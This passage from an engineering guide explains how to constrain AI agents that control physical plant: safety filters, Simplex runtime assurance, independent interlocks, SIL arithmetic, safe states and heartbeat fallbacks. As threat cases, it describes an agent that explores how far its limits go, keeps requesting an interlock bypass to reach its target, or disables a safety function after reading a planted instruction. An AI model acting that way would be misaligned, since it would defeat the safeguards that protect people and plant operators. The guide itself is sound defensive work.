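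Sometimes the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. Suppose a pipe brings another 20 kW of heat into the tank when F is already 95 °C. The filter can only turn the heater down to zero, so the water keeps warming. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies such conflicts between safety limits and actuator limits. For linear systems with simple limits, it derives tests that show in advance where a solution exists. An owner should ask for an equivalent test before relying on a filter, because the optimisation can fail at the edge of the envelope, where the filter is most needed.

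A filtered system can also stay inside its envelope but get stuck before finishing its task. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) simulated a controller steering towards a goal past a circular obstacle. The filter prevented every collision, but from some starting points the system came to rest at the edge of the obstacle and stayed there. After the controller was trained further together with the filter, every simulated path reached the goal.

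### The Simplex architecture

Replacing the controller is cruder than correcting its commands, but often easier to check. The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They wanted to solve a problem in industry, where people running factories were afraid to update their control software. They describe a plant that never adopted a proven improvement because the last change to its control program had stopped production. In a demonstration, they used a computer to balance an upright pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into the control program while it was running. The bugs could not make the control worse than it had been before the changes.

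Simplex combines an untrusted controller with a monitor, a switching rule and a simple fallback controller. Hobbs and colleagues call the wider family of such designs *runtime assurance*. With an agent in charge of the tank and a decision every minute, one cycle might look like this:

1. The water is at 91.0 °C after several minutes at full power, and the agent requests another minute at 100 kW.
2. The monitor calculates where the request would lead. The heat already on its way will bring the water to 93.9 °C, and another minute at full power would bring it to 95.3 °C.
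3. The switching rule compares this result with the safe set and rejects the command. It would have accepted 50 kW, which leads to 94.6 °C.
4. The fallback controller takes over and puts the tank in its safe state, here by switching the heater off.
5. The agent regains control when a separate condition holds, for example after the water has stayed below 88 °C for ten minutes.

The fifth step keeps the monitor itself from causing damage. If the agent regained control as soon as the water was back in the safe set, it might immediately request full power again, and the heater would switch on and off at the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues call this *chatter* and warn that it can wear out actuators. A *latched* design keeps the fallback in control until the release condition holds, which in some systems includes approval from a person.

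The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows every other command, without judging whether it is a good idea (Sha, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*). The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised, but should stay within the conditions that a simpler secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had more than 25 years of service behind them.

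In the original design, engineers prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. The fallback controller keeps proposing complete recovery plans, and the monitor accepts a new command only if it has verified a plan for returning to safety afterwards. If the next check fails, the system follows the last verified plan. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally produced unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably never collided. The proof covers a mathematical model of the aircraft, so the warning about half-full tanks also applies here.

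Every version depends on the monitor and the fallback running on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three share an operating system, a crash of that system stops the monitor and the fallback along with the controller. *S3A* (2012) describes a variant that runs the monitor and the fallback on a separate chip, which also protects the plant if malware infects the controller.

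### Runtime assurance around language models

Runtime assurance suits language models because it makes no assumptions about how the main controller works. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the monitor doesn't become harder to check as the controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to recheck it when the controller changes. This largely solves the problem that every update to an agent invalidates its test record. Hobbs and colleagues still want some independent confidence in the main controller, and regard runtime assurance as an addition to it.

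*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer of this kind for vehicles, drones and robots that contain language models and similar systems. The layer would be the last of several defences, after testing and formal verification. The paper is a research agenda, so it reports no failure rates. For buildings, Neubauer and colleagues' minimum package for deployment includes a fallback controller and hard-coded limits outside the language model. The limits must hold however the model fails and however slowly it responds.

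*ThermoLLM* has both but is not a full Simplex system, because its fallback takes over only when the model's answer is invalid or missing. A Simplex monitor would also reject a valid answer that the building's current state made dangerous. This difference hardly matters in an office, where any setpoint within the permitted range is tolerable in almost any state, but it determines whether the hot-water tank stays within its limit.

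Du and Chan find that guarantees weaken as a language model gets closer to the actuators. Guarantees are strongest for models that write control programs for engineers to verify before use. RT-2, which turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements, has essentially no formal guarantees. This finding is compatible with the claim that the main controller is irrelevant, because Du and Chan mostly describe guarantees for the model and its control loop, and runtime assurance moves the guarantee to the monitor. But direct control of actuators makes monitoring harder. The monitor has to react before one bad command can do damage, and it needs a model of the fast physical behaviour that a conventional controller would otherwise handle.

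Before connecting an agent, an owner can examine its proposals to find out how often a monitor would have to step in. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test for a chemical reactor and a distillation column. It judges the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because an agent may correctly recognise a loss of cooling and still recommend something dangerous. An acceptable action must pass every safety check, and "hold" or "escalate" can count as a correct answer.

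The test also simulates the consequences over a fixed period that the agent cannot shorten. This matters for any slow system. In the tank, heat arrives two minutes after a command, so a simulation of only the next minute would show no effect from the latest command. Misra and colleagues stress that a pass is neither a safety certificate nor permission to let the agent control a plant.

### The cost of caution

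Most plant managers will first object that a cautious envelope wastes capacity. Heating the tank from 20 °C to 91 °C instead of 95 °C stores about 5% less heat. In Joo and Kim's plant, the permitted range for the supply-air setpoint would have let the agents warm the chamber by about 1 °C. The cumulative limit on changes reduced this to about 0.5 °C, slightly less than the 0.6 °C the task required. For a chamber that takes hours to respond, a looser limit on commands combined with a direct limit on the chamber temperature might have been just as safe.

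Too many interventions can also lead people to remove the protection. The best evidence on automatic protection comes from a system on F-16 fighter jets that prevents collisions with the ground. It continuously predicts the path of an automatic recovery and takes over when that path, plus a buffer, would touch the terrain. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

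Its developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From these flights they concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before it was too late to avoid the ground. One pilot said a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off.

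An agent's owner might get annoyed by unnecessary interventions and widen the limits or bypass the monitor. The right balance between unnecessary and missed interventions depends on how much harm each does. Lift doors that reopen for no reason are a small inconvenience, so their sensors can be very cautious. Better equipment often reduces both kinds of error. Shortening the tank's delay from two minutes to 30 seconds allows a cut-off point more than 2 °C higher with no loss of safety.

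### When the state is uncertain

So far, the monitor has known the state of the equipment to within a small error. The warehouse robot described by Or, who runs a company in this field, is a harder case because a pallet blocks its view. Its stopping distance is

d = v·τ + v²/(2a) + margin

At 1.2 metres per second, the robot needs 0.95 metres but has only 0.8 metres of reliable clearance, so the monitor must refuse the command. The robot would stop 5 centimetres short of the pallet if every figure were exact, but the margin is there because such figures rarely are.

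A safety filter could slow the robot down as the clearance its sensors can confirm shrinks, instead of stopping it. With a delay τ of 0.25 seconds, braking a of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the equation gives a speed limit v of about 1.04 metres per second for a clearance d of 0.8 metres. With 0.5 metres of clearance the limit would be 0.66 metres per second, and with 0.2 metres the robot would have to stand still.

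Or generalises this into a worst-case check. Let U be the set of all states that the robot could be in, given its measurements, and let c(a, s) ≤ 0 mean that action a is safe in state s. The monitor approves a only if

max c(a, s) ≤ 0 over all s in U

The tank's 1 °C allowance for sensor error is a simple case of the same rule. If measurements are old or contradictory, U grows and the monitor permits less. But the check works only if U contains the true state. A monitor that used the out-of-date map would treat the aisle as open and approve full speed.

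A broken sensor causes the same problem, and no reasonable margin covers it. If the tank's sensor is stuck at 60 °C, a cut-off at 91 °C never triggers. The monitor can catch some of these faults by checking whether the readings make physical sense. For example, five minutes at full power should warm the full tank by about 7 °C. If the reading doesn't move, then the sensor, the heater or the model is wrong, and the monitor should cut the power immediately. A second, independent sensor catches faults that this check would miss, such as a reading that rises normally but is always 10 degrees too low.

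The right response to a detected fault depends on who else is in control. The F-16 system deactivates itself when a supporting sensor fails, because bad navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. That makes sense with a pilot at the controls, but when only an agent is in charge of the tank, a missing temperature reading should stop the heater.

### Hazards without a measurable boundary

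A barrier function needs a boundary defined by something the equipment can measure. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a care robot that must not disturb residents during rest periods or enter a bathroom with its cameras on. The robot could break both rules while moving slowly and touching nothing. They argue that no single check can cover a plan's purpose, the surroundings in which the robot carries it out and the physics of its movements, because the information needed for each becomes available at a different time. They therefore propose a separate layer for each.

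Designers can often find measurable substitutes for rules about people. In the care robot, the first layer turns these rules into caps on speed, force and distance, and into off-limits places and times. A lower layer can enforce these limits without a model of privacy. But the substitutes may leave gaps. For example, a ban on entering bedrooms between one and three o'clock doesn't protect a resident who falls asleep at four.

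Another option is to learn the boundary from labelled examples. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) does this for limits that are hard to write as equations. In simulation, its learned measure of danger scored 0.99 out of 1 at distinguishing safe from unsafe situations, counting both missed and false warnings. This evidence is statistical and applies only to situations like those tested. It is therefore difficult to prove that rare failures of the monitor are rare enough, as it is for the agent.

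A learned filter can add useful protection on top of limits on speed and force, but it shouldn't be the only protection where one mistake could seriously hurt someone. If nobody can express the hazard in measurable terms, even through a substitute measure, the system does not meet the criterion for that action, and the agent should only advise a person who can judge the situation.

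## What makes an interlock independent of the agent?

An interlock is independent of the agent if it still works after the agent sends the worst possible command, and after a fault or an intruder disables everything the agent uses. It therefore needs its own sensor, power and wiring, and the agent must be unable to change it or switch it off. Many monitors and safety filters don't meet this standard, because they share a network and sensors with the agent. Where a wrong command could injure someone, the owner needs an independent interlock to back them up.

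The interlock must also be reliable enough for how often it has to act. An agent can trigger it so much more often that a level of reliability that was adequate for years is no longer enough.

### Mechanical, electrical and programmed interlocks

A mechanical interlock responds directly to a physical quantity such as pressure or heat. In a boiler's relief valve, a spring holds the valve shut until the steam pushes harder than the spring. No command can change that, although the valve can rust or clog.

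An electrical interlock is a switch in the circuit that powers the actuator. In a lift, each door closes a contact in the motor's circuit when it shuts, so the motor gets no power while a door is open, whatever command the controller sends. Someone would have to go to the lift and change the wiring to bypass it.

A programmed interlock runs on a small dedicated computer, usually called a safety controller. It can combine several measurements or wait a few seconds before acting, which is hard to do with springs and switches. But its program may contain mistakes, and anyone who can load a new program can remove the protection.

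Engineers call a plant's separate safety system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, a *safety instrumented system*. The logic can be a safety controller or a set of relays. The term comes from IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for refineries, chemical plants and similar industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reprints the 2003 edition, which a 2016 edition replaced.

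Ed Marszal, who sits on a committee that develops the standard, explains it on the podcast of his consultancy, Kenexis, using the example of a fired heater. This furnace burns gas to heat a liquid, such as oil, as it flows through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat, burst and spill oil into the flames. The ordinary controller regulates the flame with one valve. A fully separate safety system measures the liquid's flow with its own sensor, and its own logic closes a second valve in the gas line when that flow is too low.

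### Software in place of interlocks: the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated patients with either an electron beam or X-rays. To produce X-rays it needed a beam about 100 times stronger, and a turntable had to move a metal filter into the beam's path to spread and weaken it. If the strong beam came on without the filter, the patient received a massive overdose.

The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the manufacturer, AECL, decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the later Therac-25 and relied more on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. An AECL technician estimated that one patient had received 13,000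 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

The best evidence for hardware interlocks comes from two radiation therapy machines, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, that shared a software error. Leveson and Turner link this error to the Therac-25 deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but the Therac-20's hardware interlocks kept the error from injuring anyone.

AECL's safety analysis had left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justification. After the second overdose, AECL could not reproduce the fault but blamed a faulty switch, redesigned the switch assembly and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. More overdoses followed. The eventual corrections included a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse of unsafe radiation. The FDA, the US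 regulator of medical devices, also demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable.

Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) found that engineers in medicine, aviation and nuclear power were still often replacing them with software. An old pressure switch is most useful when an agent is wrong, but an owner who connects a capable agent may also be tempted to replace the switch because it looks redundant.

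### Four tests of independence

First, the interlock must not share a sensor with the agent. If both read a flow meter that is stuck at its normal value, the agent keeps the flame high and the interlock does not trip. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, a single event that defeats several protections at once. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous command in 10 and an interlock fails on one demand in 500. If the failures are independent, both fail only once in 5,000 times, but if both depend on a sensor that is stuck once in 1,000 times, they fail together at least that often.

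Two separate sensors may not be enough. Marszal points out that the connections of two flow meters can clog at the same time because they carry the same fluid. Measuring tube temperature as well as flow would avoid this. A sensor must also work in the dangerous state it is meant to detect. In the Therac-25, the strong beam overwhelmed the radiation detectors, which then indicated a low dose.

Second, the interlock must not depend on the agent's power supply or network. The simplest design uses power to hold the gas valve open, so a power cut closes it. For equipment that doesn't go to its safe state when the power fails, the Bureau of Indian Standards text requires a backup supply and a way to detect the loss. The safety system can still send measurements to the agent, as long as a failure of the connection can't impair the protection. Adding a backup controller to the control system doesn't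 provide an independent interlock because, as Marszal explains, the backup shares parts and software with the main controller and takes over only if the system detects that the main controller has failed.

Third, the agent must not be able to write to any part of the interlock. IEC 61511 requires protection for sensor settings as well as the program. An agent that could change a flow meter's range could make a trickle look like a normal flow without touching the interlock's logic.

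In August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety system of an industrial plant, according to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017) reports that the malware could reprogram the safety controllers over a network. The plant had connected its safety system to the operations network, against standard practice, and the controller's key switch was in the programming position, according to Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*.

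The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove the key, lock it away and show operators an alarm whenever the switch is in that position. The same precautions work against an agent. On a network like this one, an agent with engineering tools might have had much the same access as the attackers without needing malware. It could then disable a safety function by mistake, or because someone had planted an instruction in a document it read. According to Kenexis, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 also requires a security risk assessment of the safety system.

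Fourth, the agent must not be able to use or request a bypass. Technicians sometimes need to bypass an interlock, for example to test a sensor while the plant is running. IEC 61511 requires a key lock or password on bypass switches, and an alarm or a procedure that alerts the operator. A key is safer when an agent is on the network, because the agent may find a password in a manual or an old message. Requests must be ruled out too, because an agent may keep asking if a bypass would help it reach its target, and a supervisor who approves dozens of sensible proposals a day may approve this one as well. The agent must also not be able to reset the interlock, or request a reset, after the interlock has acted.

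### How often a safety function may fail

A *safety function* is a specified protective action, such as closing the gas valve when the flow is too low. A *demand* is an occasion when the function has to act. The *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the average probability that the function doesn't work when a demand arrives.

A safety function that rarely acts can be broken for a long time before anyone notices, so technicians test it at regular intervals. Suppose dangerous hidden failures occur at a rate λ and the tests are τ apart. Just after a test, the probability that the function is broken is close to zero, and just before the next test it is about λτ. The average is

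PFD ≈ λτ/2

For example, a function that fails dangerously once in 250 years and is tested yearly has a PFD of 0.004 × 1/2 = 0.002, or one in 500.

If there are d demands a year, the accident rate is

h = d × PFD

This formula, from IEC guidance quoted in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, holds only if the safety function is adequately independent of the equipment and controls that cause the demands.

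The formula overestimates the accident rate when demands are frequent. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* gives the example of a machine with a demand every hour. A function that fails on one demand in 10 would seem to allow an accident roughly once a shift. But each failure of the function leads to at most one accident before someone repairs the function, so accidents can't be more frequent than dangerous failures. Engineers therefore use the number of dangerous failures per hour when demands are frequent.

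The general standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for each measure. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) lists the limits.

| Level | Low demand: how often the function may fail | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 demands | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
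| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Low demand means at most one demand a year. The IEC, which publishes the standard, also has a definition that limits demands to twice the test frequency. This second limit follows from the formula, because at d = 2/τ the accident rate is (2/τ) × (λτ/2) = λ, the highest rate possible. Marszal argues in another Kenexis episode that test frequency should decide between the two measures, and that the once-a-year limit is technically wrong. Lundteigen and Rausand also question that limit in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*.

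### How an agent can invalidate a safety calculation

Suppose the oil in the fired heater stops flowing only when the pump breaks down, which happens once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. If the safety function fails, a tube bursts, and the owner tolerates one such accident in 10,000 years. The function may then fail with a probability of

PFD = 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002

That is one demand in 500, which requires SIL 2. The function that fails dangerously once in 250 years and is tested yearly is just good enough.

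The owner now lets an agent set the oil flow and the flame. It discovers that a lower flow saves pumping energy and explores how low it can go. Together with the pump failures, this raises the number of demands to two a year. The high-demand measure now applies, and the target is one dangerous failure in 10,000 years:

0.0001 / 8,760 hours ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

This requires SIL 3. The existing function has about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, 40 times too many.

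The accident rate rises somewhat less. Analog Devices quotes a formula from an IEC technical report that covers both low and high demand:

h = λ × (1 − e^(−dτ/2))

The expression in brackets approximates the chance that a demand arrives before the next test reveals the failure. With the safety system unchanged, two demands a year give h = 0.004 × 0.63 ≈ 0.0025, or one accident about every 400 years instead of every 10,000.

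Continuing to use the low-demand measure would give a target of one failure in 20,000 demands, which is SIL 4. With yearly tests, that target also requires a failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the owner needs the same equipment under either measure, even though the SIL label differs.

Two demands a year is an assumption, and a cautious agent might cause far fewer. But Joo and Kim's safety layer refused 25 commands in 14 runs, so an agent that tests its limits on a more dangerous plant could easily cause two a year. IEC 61511 requires a record of the demand rate assumed in the original calculation. The owner should redo that calculation before connecting the agent and then count the demands. If the true rate were still 0.05 a year, the chance of two or more in one year would be about one in 800, so a second demand within a year is a good reason to disconnect the agent and investigate.

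### How much credit an agent can earn

IEC 61511 limits how reliable an ordinary control system, one not designed to the standard, may be assumed to be in a safety calculation. If the system's failures can place demands on the interlock, the calculation must assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years. Marszal considers this pessimistic for most control loops, but notes that staff often change the loops without a formal review.

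A risk calculation may credit an ordinary control system, used as a protection, with reducing risk by at most a factor of 10. The 2003 edition was slightly stricter and required a factor below 10. The calculation may include two protections that run through the same control system, or only one if that system caused the demand. Each protection must be independent enough to deliver the reduction claimed for it, and anyone who wants more credit must design the system to the full standard.

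An agent that changes setpoints through the control system is best treated as part of that system, although these limits don't mention agents. The table applies the limits to the fired heater. The monitor checks the agent's commands and has qualified for the full factor of 10, but it doesn't protect against pump failures.

| Source of demands | Demands a year | Target for the safety function | Level |
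|---|---|---|---|
| Pump failures only | 0.05 | 1 failure in 500 demands | SIL 2 |
| Pump, and an agent with the lowest failure rate allowed | 0.138 | 1 in 1,380 | SIL 3 |
| The same, with a monitor | 0.059 | 1 in 590 | SIL 2 |
| Pump and exploring agent | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour | SIL 3 |
| The same, with a monitor | 0.245 | 1 in 2,450 | SIL 3 |

Even an agent that makes a dangerous mistake only once in 11 years raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3 if nothing else checks its commands. A good monitor brings the requirement back to SIL 2, although the existing function would still need slightly more frequent tests. The monitor isn't enough for the exploring agent, so the owner would have to improve the safety function or stop the agent from changing the flow.

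An agent could also act as a protection, for example by turning down the flame when it notices that the pump has failed. It should get no credit against demands that it causes itself, because whatever misled it may still be misleading it. It could conceivably get credit for reducing the risk from pump failures by a factor of 10. If the agent correctly handled 29 representative pump failures in a row, the owner could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10 cases, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05.

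The other conditions are harder to meet. Marszal lists independence, protection against tampering and controlled changes among them, and an agent whose provider can update the model without notice fails at least the last one. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, written for British inspectors, also calls for regular tests and controlled access to software, even at this modest level of credit. In most installations, the agent should therefore get no credit. AI is even less suitable above a factor of 10. The 2003 edition explicitly excludes it from safety controllers accepted at SIL 2 because of their record in earlier use.

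Leveson's more basic objection is that nobody can assign a probability to the specific software flaws that lead to serious losses, and that risk assessments tend to omit whatever is hard to quantify. An agent's demand rate is hard to quantify because it depends on the agent's goal, its model version and perhaps an attacker.

The high-demand measure avoids this problem because accidents can't be more frequent than dangerous failures of the safety function, however many demands the agent causes. The 2003 edition allows designers to specify any safety function by its failures per hour, which removes the demand rate from the calculation. A function that meets 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour protects the fired heater whether the agent causes two demands a year or two hundred, as long as frequent use doesn't wear out the valve. Meeting that target is expensive, but the owner no longer has to predict the agent's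 behaviour. Leveson's objection still applies to any software inside the interlock, which is a good reason to keep the interlock's logic simple or use relays.

### Needless trips and bypasses

Operators may bypass an interlock that stops the plant for no reason, just as they may bypass an overcautious monitor. These needless stops, called *spurious trips*, can be expensive. After a fired heater's flame goes out, staff must purge the firebox and repeat the lighting sequence, which can spoil the product or force them to restart other equipment. Spurious trips can also be dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a railway whose signalling system trips needlessly, so staff have to direct the trains by hand for a while and may let two onto the same section of track.

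The Therac-25 shows how quickly people get used to interruptions. At one clinic, the machine reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and operators could resume treatment by pressing a single key. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. Before the second known overdose, the machine stopped and indicated that it had given no dose. The operator resumed treatment four times, and each time the machine stopped again with the same message.

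But these were software warnings with cryptic codes that anyone at the keyboard could override. They are a reason to reduce false alarms and make overrides harder, not to abandon interlocks. IEC 61511 requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips along with the required SIL.

One way to reduce spurious trips is to install three identical sensors and act when at least two of them detect danger. A single faulty sensor can then neither stop the plant nor prevent a necessary trip. If each sensor independently misses a loss of flow one time in 100, at least two of them miss it about three times in 10,000. But if one failure in 20 is due to clogging that affects all three, this adds another five misses in 10,000, more than the independent failures contribute.

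A milder action can also come before the trip. Marszal describes plants whose ordinary control system turns the flame down to a minimum when the flow drops. The tubes stay cool enough and the flame stays lit, so nobody has to restart the heater. Because tubes often take many minutes to overheat, some plants also delay the main trip to give this action time to work. With an agent in control, the monitor can likewise stop most of the agent's excursions before they cause a trip if its limits are tighter than the interlock's, though this makes the operating range slightly smaller.

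If the agent keeps causing trips anyway, the trips aren't needless, and the owner should restrict the agent rather than the interlock. Maintenance does require some bypasses, and the key that disables the interlock for them could also disconnect the agent from the actuators. The agent would then never control the heater without the protection that the safety calculation assumes.

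## What is the safe state, and how does the system reach it?

For many systems, including the fired heater, the safe state is off, and they can reach it without the agent's help when a spring shuts a valve or applies a brake. But some systems have to keep running, and for others the safe state changes from one moment to the next.

### When off is safe

A power press shapes metal between two dies and is safe once the dies stop moving. In a common design, compressed air holds the brake off against springs, which apply the brake if the air or electricity fails. A spring likewise shuts a burner's gas valve when the power fails. Engineers call such equipment *fail-safe* because the failure itself moves it to the safe state.

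The designer has to decide for each valve whether it should spring open or shut. In a reactor like the one in *From Detection to Action*, where the reaction gives off heat, the feed valve should spring shut but the cooling valve should spring open. Shutting both would leave a hot reaction without cooling. Even the fired heater needs its oil pump to keep running for a while after the gas is off, because the hot furnace walls keep heating the tubes.

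Many motor-driven valves in buildings have no spring and stay where they are when the power fails. If a valve loses its command signal but keeps its power, its settings determine whether it opens, closes or stays put. An owner should test both failures, since a valve that closes in one test may stay open in the other.

### When off is dangerous

Some equipment is dangerous to stop, so it has to be *fail-operational*, meaning that it keeps performing its essential function after a fault. If a ventilator switches off, a patient who can't breathe alone may die within minutes. A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a collision. Smoke-extraction fans have to run during a fire, when heat may be destroying their cables. After a fault, the equipment can perform a reduced function, as when an insulin pump goes back to a preset dose rate, and it has to keep going only until someone repairs it or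 takes over.

Fail-operational equipment usually needs a second power supply and a second controller, which cost far more than a spring that returns equipment to a safe position. The agent must also have no access to the backup. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), less critical networks should not be able to control the generators and backup batteries of vital systems.

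For a heated building in frost, off is safe at first. Suppose it is 20 °C inside and −10 °C outside, and the building loses heat with a time constant of 50 hours. The indoor temperature after t hours without heating is

T = −10 + 30·e^(−t/50)

Without heating, the rooms cool to 5 °C in about 35 hours, or in 23 hours if it is −20 °C outside. Pipes in an outer wall get cold sooner, so the owner has perhaps a day to repair the heating.

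### A safe state that depends on the moment

A simple frost thermostat, separate from the agent, can switch the heating on whenever the temperature falls below 5 °C. The safe state is then "off unless it is nearly freezing", and one reliable measurement is enough to determine whether the heating should be on. A fallback that depends on more information is more likely to put the system in the wrong state.

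On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her too. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the taxi's software could respond to a collision by pulling out of traffic or by staying still, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. The software wrongly classified this impact as a side collision, and the taxi pulled over with the woman trapped underneath.

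*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over. The taxi stopped early only because it detected abnormal wheel slip, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure, so the harm came from a working fallback that had misclassified the situation.

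Such a car aims for a stopped position that the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that this is only a stable stop, and that another action may carry less risk. Koopman also suggests, plausibly, that Cruise chose its design because earlier robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets. Despite that pressure, Koopman would have the car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. This seems right, because moving could cause an injury that nobody can undo, and the car can still move after the wait.

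Cruise issued an update that would have kept the taxi still. It estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 recalled vehicles drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years. A fallback acts so rarely that ordinary driving reveals little about it, so designers have to test it in the confusing situations that trigger it.

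### When the agent goes silent

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends that every process that uses AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that owners set thresholds of performance and safety below which it does so. The simplest failure to detect is that the agent has stopped sending messages. The agent's software regularly sends a short message called a *heartbeat*, and if none arrives within a set time, called the *timeout*, the fallback controller takes over.

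The longest acceptable timeout depends on the equipment:

t_timeout ≤ t_harm − t_takeover − t_response

Here t_harm is the time until harm could begin, t_takeover is the time the fallback needs to take control, and t_response is the time the fallback's action needs to have an effect. In the reactor example on human approval, harm could begin after 300 seconds, and the cooling needed 120 seconds to have an effect. If the takeover needs 10 seconds, the timeout can be at most 300 − 10 − 120 = 170 seconds.

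A very short timeout would cause needless takeovers, because networks occasionally lose messages. The table is based on the assumption that heartbeats are sent every 10 seconds and that the network loses one in 100 at random.

| Missed heartbeats before takeover | Timeout | Needless takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 86 a day |
| 2 | 20 seconds | About 1 a day |
| 3 | 30 seconds | About 3 a year |
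| 4 | 40 seconds | About 1 in 30 years |

Real networks tend to lose several messages in a row, so a designer might choose 60 or 90 seconds, which is still well below the limit.

A heartbeat shows only that some program is running. The model behind it may be stuck, so the equipment also needs a timeout that limits how long it waits for a new decision. In Vyas and Mercangöz's heater experiment, a decision took up to 73 seconds, which a timeout of 150 seconds would allow. But if the reactor could warm twice as fast, harm could begin after 150 seconds and the longest acceptable timeout would be 20 seconds. An agent that can take 73 seconds to decide should not control such a reactor unless the owner finds a faster way to cool it.

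The fallback can keep the agent's last value or move to a default. As with the room heater, keeping the last value is suitable for a setpoint but not for a command that leaves a heating element on at full power. The last value may also be wrong, since whatever stopped the agent's commands may have corrupted the final one. A sensible compromise is to hold the last value for a limited time, only if it would be safe throughout, and then move gradually to the default.

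The transfer itself can cause a jolt. Most conventional controllers add a term proportional to the current error to a running total of past errors. If such a controller sits idle while the agent operates a valve, its total keeps growing, and it may demand a very different valve position as soon as it takes over. For example, the valve might be 40% open when the idle controller calls for 75%. To prevent the jump, the idle controller continually resets its total to match the real valve position:

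total = current position − gain × error

With a gain of 5 percentage points per degree and an error of 3 degrees, the proportional term is 15%, so the integral total is set to 40 − 15 = 25%. The controller then starts at exactly 40% and adjusts the valve from there. Engineers call this *bumpless transfer*. An interlock should skip this step, because a gas valve that has to close should close at once.

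An alarm then has to alert a person that the agent is no longer in control, and report the equipment's state and how long the fallback can keep it safe. The equipment should send the alarm directly, since the agent may be unable to. CISA also wants incident procedures to explain how staff can bypass or replace a failed AI system, so the alarm could point to the relevant page.

When the connection returns, the equipment should discard any commands queued during the outage, because an order to open a valve may be dangerous if carried out 20 minutes late. It should also make the agent read the current measurements before sending new commands. After a short network fault, control can return automatically once conditions have been stable for a while. After a protective trip, a person should find the cause before approving the restart. The agent might start again with permission only to advise,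 so that staff can check its first few proposals.

### Stop categories and the emergency stop

Machines don't all stop in the same way. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories.

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
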